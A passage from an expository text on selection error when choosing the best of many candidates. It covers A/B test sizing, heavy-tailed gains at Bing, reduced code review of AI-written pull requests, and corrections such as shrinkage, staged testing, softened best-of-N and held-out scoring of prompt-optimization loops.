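where δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. A test of this size catches a real difference of δ four times out of five, and raises a false alarm one time in 20 when the two versions are equally good. Raising a 5% purchase rate by a twentieth, to 5.25%, makes δ 0.25 percentage points, so each version needs about 120,000 users and 10,000 versions need 1.2 billion.

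That lift is optimistic. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have run large testing programs, call it a large win and say typical lifts are below 1%. Detecting a 1% lift takes about 3 million users per version.

The rule is also designed for comparing two versions. With 120,000 users, a page's measured rate has an error of about 0.06 points. The luckiest of 10,000 equally good pages would look 0.24 points better than it is, which is nearly the whole lift the test is supposed to detect.

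Small tests can show large effects that bigger tests don't reproduce. In a published marketing experiment with 919 visits, rounded buttons got 55% more clicks than square ones. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with about two to three million users each and measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The original test doesn't measure selection error, because it didn't pick a winner from a large pool, but it does show how large a gap luck can produce with about 450 visits per version.

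### A fixed budget spread over more candidates

Suppose the web firm has 500,000 visitors in total and every page sells to 5% of its visitors in the long run. The table gives the sales rate that the top-ranked page would typically record as the firm adds pages.

| Pages | Visitors per page | Typical measured rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 5.15% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 8.4% |
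| 10,000 | 50 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 80% |
| 500,000 | 1 | 100% (about 25,000 pages tie) |

Any amount above 5% is overestimate. Splitting a fixed budget among N candidates makes the error variance σ² proportional to N, so with normal errors the overestimate grows like √N · κ(N), where κ(N) is the expected largest of N standard normal errors. From 10 candidates to a million, √N grows 316-fold and κ(N) grows 3.2-fold, so the overestimate would grow about 1,000-fold. A purchase rate can't exceed 100%, so its overestimate stops growing before then.

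To keep the overestimate constant, the firm would have to shrink each page's error by that factor of 3.2, which takes ten times as many visitors per page. It would also have 100,000 times as many pages, a million instead of ten, so the total number of visits would rise a million-fold, to 500 billion.

If the pages really differ, a larger pool also contains better ones, which raises the true gain, while larger errors lower it. The earlier formula for the true gain, s²κ(N)/√(s² + σ²), still applies, but σ² now rises with N. The next table sets s = 1 and uses a budget that gives σ² = 0.001 · N, so errors are as large as the real differences at 1,000 candidates.

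| N | Error variance | True gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 44 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.15 | 154 |

The true gain peaks at about 2.5 with roughly 300 candidates. Beyond the peak, the errors outweigh the real differences between candidates, and the gain shrinks like κ(N)/√N. This decline occurs even without heavy tails or a link between error and quality. Increasing the budget tenfold moves the peak to about 1,900 candidates but raises the gain there only to 3.1.

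With realistic lifts, the best number of pages to test is small. Suppose the pages' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, or 1% of the 5% rate, which fits the lifts that Kohavi and colleagues describe. With 500,000 visitors, the firm does best by testing about eight pages, which gives an expected true gain of 0.035 points. Testing 1,000 pages gives an expected true gain of only 0.008 points, and the winner's measured rate is about three points above its true rate. If one model writes all the pages, they probably differ even less, which lowers the best number further.

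Generating a million pages does no harm as long as the firm doesn't split its visitors among all of them. The pages cost $5,000, but they are useful only if the firm can choose the eight to show live visitors without testing all million on them.

### Cheap scores in place of live tests

The usual alternative to testing pages on visitors is to score them with a model that predicts clicks or an AI judge that reads every page. This scoring doesn't use visitors, so the error in each score doesn't grow with N. But much of that error is metric mismatch, which remains even if the judge scores each page ten times and the scores are averaged.

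A weak proxy can still beat an accurate live test. With independent normal errors, the true gain is r · s · κ(N), where r is the correlation between score and true value. The AI judge that scored chat answers had an r of 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. If a judge of web pages did equally well, which is not a safe assumption, picking the page it scored highest out of 10,000 would give an expected true gain of 0.052 points, compared with 0.035 from the best live test. Any correlation above about 0.18 would beat the live test.

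This argument's weakness is its assumption about errors. A judge that favors pages with countdown clocks overrates pages that lose customers, and a larger pool contains more of them. The correlation between the judge's scores and long-run sales could be close to zero or negative, and no one could tell from the scores alone. An obvious compromise is to use the judge to draw up a shortlist and then choose a page from it by testing on live visitors. The next section covers this kind of staged testing.

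Even companies with enormous traffic rely on proxies. In an early draft titled *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analyzed 1,466 experiments, averaging 19 million users each, on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bing's engineers care most about two measures of long-run engagement, but changes in these are hard to detect, so the engineers base most decisions on short-run measures, such as the share of searches in which users found what they wanted (the "success rate").

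In the draft's summary statistics, the measured effects on one long-run measure had a standard deviation of 0.158%, the same as their average standard error, so noise alone could have produced this much variation. For the success rate, the standard deviation was 0.063% and the average standard error 0.029%, so that measure does separate some ideas from others. With 19 million users per test, Bing could select ideas on the success rate, a proxy, but hardly at all on the long-run results its engineers considered more important.

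### The case for testing many ideas briefly

The calculations so far assume that true values are normally distributed. If instead a few candidates are far better than the rest, a firm can gain from generating many candidates, even with rough tests.

*An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) treats product development as a search for the most profitable design. A company pays to test each design and keeps the best one. The best number of designs to test depends on the cost of a test, the scale of the profits and the shape of the profit distribution's upper tail.

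A simplified version, in which each test costs c and reveals the design's true profit, shows why the tail matters. The company should keep adding designs until one more would raise the expected best profit by less than c. If profits are exponentially distributed with mean b, the Nth design raises the expected best profit by b/N, as in the light-bulb example, so the company should stop at N = b/c. Its total spending is then b, whatever a test costs. If b is $10,000, the company should test 100 designs at $100 each or 10,000 designs at $1 each, spending $10,000 either way.

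With power-law profits, cheaper tests justify a larger budget. Suppose the chance that a profit exceeds x is (x/b)^(−3), again with b = $10,000. At $100 per test, the company should test about 300 designs and spend $30,000, and its best design earns about $91,000 on average. At $1 per test, it should test about 300,000 designs and spend $300,000, and its best design earns about $910,000 on average.

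AI lowers only part of c, the cost per design. If a design costs $50 to draw up and $100 to test, making the drawing free cuts c by a third. In the exponential case, that raises the best number of designs from 67 to 100. A thousandfold increase would require testing to become cheap too.

This version also assumes that a test reveals the true value. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. A firm divides a fixed number of users among its ideas, and each test gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. After seeing the results, the firm ships every idea it expects to help. Its main choice is between a few large tests (the "big" strategy) and many smaller ones (the "lean" strategy). The lean strategy is better if the true values have a sufficiently heavy tail.

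The 2018 draft puts the dividing line at a tail index of α = 3 and offers a short heuristic argument. With a fixed number of users in total, the argument works like this:

1. Splitting the users over N ideas makes each test's standard error proportional to √N.
2. The firm ships only ideas that score several standard errors above zero, so the bar h for shipping also rises like √N.
3. If true values follow a power law, the share of ideas truly above h is proportional to h^(−α), and their average value is proportional to h. Each tested idea therefore contributes about h^(1−α).
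4. All N ideas together contribute about N · (√N)^(1−α) = N^((3−α)/2).

The total value rises with N when α is below 3 and falls when α is above 3. With α = 2, testing four times as many ideas doubles the total value, even though each idea gets a quarter of the users.

A firm that ships only the top-scoring candidate faces the same threshold, apart from a slowly changing factor, but its results are less dependable. When α is between 2 and 3, the largest error grows faster with N than the largest true value does. In that range, the winner of a very large pool is usually an ordinary candidate with a lucky score, and the average gain comes from the rare pools that contain a huge success. The largest true value outgrows the largest error only when α is below 2.

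Bing's short-run measures fall in that range. The 2018 draft estimates a tail index of 1.15 for true effects on the success rate, and 0.84 to 1.32 for three similar measures. One experiment had a measured effect of 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above zero. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 points, no more than noise would produce. Most ideas did nearly nothing, but the few that worked mattered a great deal because practitioners value a 1% improvement in this measure at hundreds of millions of dollars.

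Azevedo and colleagues calculate that testing 20% more ideas, with fewer users each, would raise the expected gain by 18.49%. They add that Bing could get the extra ideas by no longer screening them before the live test. This is the opposite of the usual response when candidates are easy to generate, which is to add a screening stage. If success is hard to predict, a screen may throw out the rare idea whose gain would have justified testing all the others.

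Several things limit how far the result applies to AI-generated pools. Even a "lean" test at Bing has at least a million users, which is more traffic than many firms have in total. The estimates come from engineers' ideas for one mature product, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating to smaller or newer ones. Ten thousand variations from one prompt may contain no outliers. The draft suggests looking for ideas that are worse on average but more variable. For a firm using a language model, that would mean varying the prompts and the models, even if average quality falls somewhat.

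The model also assumes unbiased tests with normal errors. In practice, a logging fault can produce an outlier that looks like a brilliant idea, and a firm following a lean strategy would ship it. The draft tries to exclude such cases by dropping every experiment with signs of technical trouble, but some may have remained and made the tail look heavier than it is. The heavy tail also does not appear in the two long-run measures, which matter most. Their estimated tail indices were 3.8 and 4.0, in the range that favors big tests, although estimates from data this noisy are weak evidence.

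Shipping an idea also has a cost, which for software includes reviewing and maintaining the code, and cheaper idea generation doesn't lower it. *Ranking by Lifts*, a 2024 paper on large-scale A/B tests, points out that the 2020 model ignores implementation costs and false discoveries. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) adds a cost for each shipped idea. With parameters close to Bing's, a firm with no shipping cost should ship any idea that scores at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If shipping costs the equivalent of a 0.01% loss in quality, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, because a typical idea's modest positive score is probably luck.

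### What happened when code became cheap to write

Software development provides the best evidence so far on what people do when output grows faster than they can check it. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before they become part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The code was cheap but not free, as fees for the main AI tool that month were $856 per developer, or roughly $19 per pull request.

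The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The company closed the gap mostly with cheaper checks:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |

This is the substitution described above, in a real company. Its effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a slow one, because the measures do not capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain.

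The study provides little evidence about selection error in the strict sense. About 85% of the pull requests were merged by the end, so the company was mostly not picking the best of many. A developer who asked for ten versions of each change and submitted the one an AI reviewer rated highest would be running best-of-N, but the data don't record how often that happened. To measure the overestimate, experienced engineers would have to review in depth a random sample of the changes the AI reviewer approved, and their verdicts would have to be compared with the AI's.

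Open-source projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 analysis of public code from 224 organizations, found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so only part of the gap between the two groups is new. The median gap in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them.

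In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey of 239 people, 77.8% said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, but they agree with the counts from He and colleagues.

AI tools have so far increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised saved code changes by 180%, projects worked on by 50%, and software releases by 30%.

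Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing and releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified process with one writing stage and one checking stage of equal weight, that elasticity implies that doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

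Selection could produce the same gap. A developer who tries five approaches and releases the best one saves five times as many changes for one release, and that release may be better than if they had tried only one approach. Counts of changes and releases would look the same whether the cause was selection or a queue of unreviewed work. Software use, their measure of quality, gives some evidence against a large improvement. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

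App stores also come close to the fixed-budget case, with users as the testers. If the same total use is spread over more apps, the average app gets fewer downloads and ratings, and a ranking based on those ratings becomes noisier. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience rose, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether those apps were worse or users hadn't found them yet. They also cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined.

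## Ways to correct for selection and how well they work

Some corrections make the winner's score more accurate and others help pick a better winner, but few do both. If the web firm halves each page's difference from the average score, its forecast improves but the same page still wins. If it retests its ten best pages on many more visitors and launches the one that scores highest, it gets a better page, but that page's new score is still somewhat too high.

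### Shrinking the winner's score

Shrinkage multiplies a candidate's lead over the pool's average by r = s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is that of the scoring errors. This ratio is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true values. With s = 1 and σ = 2, r is 0.2, so if the top candidate of 1,000 scores 7.2 above the average, its estimated true lead is 1.4. The same r works for a pool of any size.

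*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that shrinkage is needed to reduce bias when people focus on striking results, although statisticians often describe it as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance. For example, if the true effect is one standard error and researchers report only estimates at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, 17% of studies pass, and their estimates average 2.5 standard errors.

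Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when all scores have normal errors of the same size, but it can change the winner when some scores are more reliable than others. With s = 1, a page that scores 6 above average with σ = 2 has an expected true gain of 1.2, while a page that scores 3 above average with σ = 1 has an expected true gain of 1.5.

The firm has to estimate r from its own data. It can work out σ² from the number of visitors and subtract it from the variance of the measured rates to estimate s². With 1,000 pages and 500 visitors each, σ² is 0.95 (in squared percentage points), and the measured variance has a standard error of about 0.04. If the measured variance matches what noise alone would produce, r is very probably below 8%, and the correction shrinks the winner's lead from about three points to less than 0.3.

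How well shrinkage works also depends on the value the scores are shrunk toward. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by researchers at Meta, tested this on simulated experiments. Shrinking all results toward one common value worked best when that value was the true average effect. Assuming an average of zero when the true effects were larger shrank the estimates too much. The paper's hybrid method, which adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, beat the raw score across the range tested, but common shrinkage was better when true effects were small.

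With heavy-tailed errors, no single r works, because E[V | U = u] is no longer a straight line. In the earlier pool of 10,000 candidates, where one in 10,000 has a huge fault, the top-scoring candidate has an expected true gain of 1.0, compared with about 2.2 for the tenth. A correct formula would therefore pass over a top candidate whose score is implausibly high, but using it requires knowing how common such faults are, which a small sample can't show.

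### Testing the winner again

Testing the winner again on fresh data removes the bias from sampling noise, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail. The new errors played no part in the choice, so they average zero, as they would for any other candidate. Another 500 visitors measure the winning page's rate with a standard error of about one point, while a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 47,500 visitors.

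Averaging the old score with the new one keeps half of the bias. In the example with s = 1 and σ = 2, the winner's first score is 5.8 too high on average, so the mean of the two scores is 2.9 too high. If s and σ are known and the errors are normal, the best estimate is a weighted average that gives the shrunk old score five times the weight of the new one. The shrunk score alone is typically off by 0.9 and the new score alone by 2, so shrinkage is more accurate than one equally noisy re-test when its assumptions hold. The re-test is safer when they may not hold.

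Fresh visitors do nothing about metric mismatch, which is why drug researchers rescore their top molecules with a method that makes different mistakes.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting the data is no substitute for a different method when evaluating rules that choose a treatment for each person. Past data record what happened under the treatment a person received, not under the others. Researchers often predict the missing outcomes with a model, and the rule then favors treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. A second model, trained on separate data to evaluate the rule, can make the same mistakes if both models have the wrong form or both pull uncertain predictions toward zero.

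Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 recent papers in the journal *Management Science* evaluated their rules with such models. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, in line with the 22% to 75% in published studies. That doesn't prove the published gains false. After seeing the critique, one of the research teams produced estimates that don't rely on such a model, and these supported a gain. A plain A/B test avoids the problem, because each version's average is unbiased.

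### Corrections for experiments and benchmarks

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated experiments with two versions of a treatment. Cross-fitting, one of these corrections, picks the winner on half the data, scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the scores. When the versions were equal or differed by up to half a standard deviation of individual outcomes, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the chosen version's performance. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected score did best.

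Uncorrected scores were best for choosing a version whenever the versions really differed. They use all the data to compare versions, while cross-fitting uses half at a time. Corrections also tend to make estimates more variable, so a firm that replaces its current page only if a new one is clearly better may no longer be able to tell whether one is.

Tuning a prompt on a benchmark raises the same problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Their reporting method, SIREN, starts from the shortlist of prompts the tuner kept and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in half. It uses one half to weight each prompt and the other to measure the weighted average accuracy.

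The winning prompt's score on all of these questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner. Much of that gap is probably not selection error, because the reference is the accuracy of SIREN's weighted mix of prompts, and the best prompt may really be better than the mix. The mix weights prompts nearly equally, giving a prompt that is ten points more accurate only about 10% more weight.

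Zhang and colleagues also measured the bias more directly by picking the winner on one half of the questions, scoring it on the other, and averaging over ten splits. The winning score on all the questions was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average. Even that gap slightly exaggerates the bias, because picking on half the questions finds a somewhat worse prompt. SIREN gives an honest estimate, but for a random choice among the shortlisted prompts rather than for the prompt a developer would normally ship.

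### Testing in stages

Staged testing improves the choice itself. A rough test of every candidate produces a shortlist, and a fresh, more careful test of the shortlist decides the winner. With the earlier budget, which gives σ = 1 for 1,000 candidates when s = 1, the best single-stage test yields a true gain of 2.5. Spending half the budget on all 1,000 candidates and the other half on the top 50 yields about 3.0, compared with 3.2 if every true value were known. The winner's score in the second test is only about 0.25 too high.

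The first stage can also be a cheap proxy. If the AI judge from the earlier example, with its correlation of 0.27, ranks 10,000 pages and the firm splits its 500,000 visitors among the top eight, the expected true gain is about 0.08 points under the same assumptions as before. The judge alone would give 0.05, and the best live test without a judge would give 0.035.

This arrangement also limits the damage from a poor judge. If the judge's scores are unrelated to sales, the shortlist is a random sample and the live test still gains about 0.035 points. If the judge prefers bad pages, with a correlation of −0.27 between its scores and sales, the shortlisted pages average 0.046 points worse than the pool, and the live test recovers only about 0.033 of that.

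The winning page's score in the live test is still about 0.11 points too high, which is more than the true gain. Measuring the page's rate with a standard error of 0.03 points would take another 500,000 visitors, as many as the whole search used. A firm that only wants a good page can skip this extra test.

Staged testing works despite heavy-tailed noise as long as the shortlist is long enough to include good candidates as well as lucky ones, because luck in one stage doesn't carry over to the next. It doesn't correct for permanent faults, so if a script makes test purchases on one page, that page will pass every stage.

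### Selecting less hard

The simplest way to limit selection is to choose from fewer candidates. If errors are independent and normally distributed, this shrinks both the overestimate and the true gain, so the score is more accurate but the choice is worse. A smaller pool improves the choice only where true value falls as scores rise. In such cases HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, can find the best number of candidates, but it needs true values.

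Softened best-of-N keeps the large pool but doesn't always take the top-scoring candidate. It picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(β·score), so a larger β favors high scores more strongly. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze this method using each answer's percentile in the reward model's ranking as its score. They prove that the KL divergence from the language model's usual output is at most

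ln(N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−β))),

which approaches β, not infinity, as N grows. In fact, if the pool is much larger than β, the softened pick has almost the same distribution of percentiles as the plain best of β candidates. A developer who wants the effect of β = 64 can therefore generate about 64 answers and take the best one, which costs less than generating thousands.

They tested the method on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with up to 256 answers per prompt and an AI judge's harmlessness rating as the true value. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse in large pools, and softening reduced the loss. These differences were small, with average harmlessness staying between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, whereas a strong reward model raised it to around 0.8. Their theory also gives conditions under which softened selection has a lower upper limit on the loss than ordinary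 best-of-N. When the reward model makes no errors, ordinary best-of-N has the lower limit. Comparing these limits doesn't show which method loses less in practice.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose another variant and prove that it eliminates the harm from selecting too hard. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats another in a direct comparison. A narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one, so a good win rate does not rule out rare, very bad answers.

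### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty from the score of any candidate that the metric is likely to misjudge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) builds such a penalty for reward models. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on ordinary answers from the language model. The penalty is the network's prediction error times a constant, so it is larger for unusual answers, which the network predicts badly.

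They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 512 answers per question, and trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best N and, after the arrow, at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
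| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty clearly reduces the loss in large pools, but accuracy with both scores still drops by 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. The figures at the best N are slightly inflated because each is the highest of several measurements. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K keeps rising with N when they use both scores, but their table shows a small fall.

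On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The method then picks the most typical answer, and typical answers are more often right. Part of the benefit may also come from format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

This kind of penalty works against errors that grow as answers become more unusual. Such errors are one explanation for the falling curves in best-of-N experiments. The penalty can't correct for a fault that typical answers share, such as a countdown clock on every page. It also works poorly when the best candidates are outliers, because it lowers their scores too.

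*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) develops a related approach that keeps the chosen answers, as a group, close to the language model's usual output. Accuracy does not fall as N grows under this approach, but for most models the approach struggled to beat ordinary best-of-N at a well-chosen N. Yu and colleagues consider it too cautious.

### Capping the score

A cap limits how much one error can add to a score, but it can change the winner only by creating ties. Suppose the chooser in the rare-fault example caps scores at 4 and picks at random among the candidates that reach the cap. In a pool of 10,000, about 23 ordinary candidates and one faulty one reach it, and the expected true gain is 2.1, compared with 1.0 without the cap. With 100,000 candidates, the expected gain is still 2.1 with the cap but about zero without it. A cap of 6 would be nearly useless at 10,000 candidates, because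 usually only a faulty candidate would reach it.

Capping each data point before averaging often has fewer drawbacks. In the logging example, a $50 order recorded as $5,000 raised a page's revenue per visitor from $2.50 to $12.40. Capping each order at $200 lowers that figure to $2.80, which is well within ordinary noise.

Capping scores can lose much of the value of selection when true values are themselves heavy-tailed. If they follow a power law with α = 3 and errors are small, the best of a million candidates is worth about 135 on average. With scores capped at 10, about 1,000 candidates tie, and a random pick among them is worth about 15 on average. Kwa and colleagues' warning about trading programs that ignore huge gains and losses applies to cases like this.

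### Corrections in self-improving loops

Hu and Tang also tested corrections for repeated selection. In each round, a language model rewrites its own instruction four times, and a loop scores the rewrites on the same test items every round. The best rewrite replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. After 20 rounds, the loop has chosen from about 80 versions. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used.

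The hypotheses were written down before the main runs, which covered question classification, classification of messages from bank customers, and grade-school math. With 16 test items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the held-out items, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, loops with 16 items recorded an average improvement of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

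Using more test items sometimes led to better instructions as well as more accurate scores. On question classification, going from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the math problems, the difference was within the noise.

Stricter acceptance rules seem a natural remedy, since in earlier runs only 4% to 39% of the new versions after the first round were real improvements. If new versions are on average 7 points worse than the current instruction, with a spread of 7, and the error of a measured gain is about 8 points, the formula for a single fresh test gives a minimum measured gain of 9 points for acceptance. With 16 items, a new version must then lead by two items instead of one.

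None of the rules beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs:

- A standard significance test with 16 items accepted only two new versions in eight runs of the smaller model on question classification, and gave up 7.4 points of real gain. For the larger model it gave up 12.3.
- A threshold based on the results of earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead.
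- Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points behind, which could be chance.

Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the test items already acts as a stricter rule for accepting a new version, because the current instruction's score is partly luck on those items and the new version has to beat it. In the first round with 16 items, accepted gains were overstated by 9.1 points on average, and their model predicted 9.0. When a new version replaced an instruction that had itself won on the same items, the gain was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 for a fresh test set. This fits their explanation, which they call lock-in, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

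Two published prompt optimizers show similar inflation in the scores they use to select prompts. GEPA rewrites a program's instructions based on its failures, and MIPROv2 searches among a fixed set of proposed instructions. The table compares their gains in selection score with their real gains, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B and a 16-item test set.

| Run | Task | Gain in selection score | Real gain |
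|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA from a one-sentence instruction | Question classification | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA from a one-sentence instruction | Bank messages | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA from a one-sentence instruction | Grade-school math | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA from its own best program | Question classification | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA from its own best program | Bank messages | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Keep-if-better loop from a competent instruction | Question classification | 12.5 | −2.2 |
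| Keep-if-better loop from a competent instruction | Bank messages | 14.1 | 0.0 |

The overstatement reached 26.5 points with a longer GEPA search and was at most about 7 points for MIPROv2. GEPA's developers measured its published gains on separate test sets, so these figures don't discredit those gains.

Reporting gains accurately took far fewer resources than selecting better candidates. The next table compares ways to estimate how much a loop with 16 items improved on its starting instruction, over 151 runs with an average real gain of 6.2 points.

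| Estimate | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's own score, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average bias without extra evaluations, but it was off by as much as 8.5 points for individual combinations of model and task, because it can't correct an error that all the candidates share. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias and added only a tenth to the number of evaluations. A single estimate from those items is still typically off by nearly as much as the average gain, and Hu and Tang calculate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Selecting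 on the items also brings the bias back, so a developer who runs ten loops and ships the one with the best result on the 64 items will again have a score that is too high.
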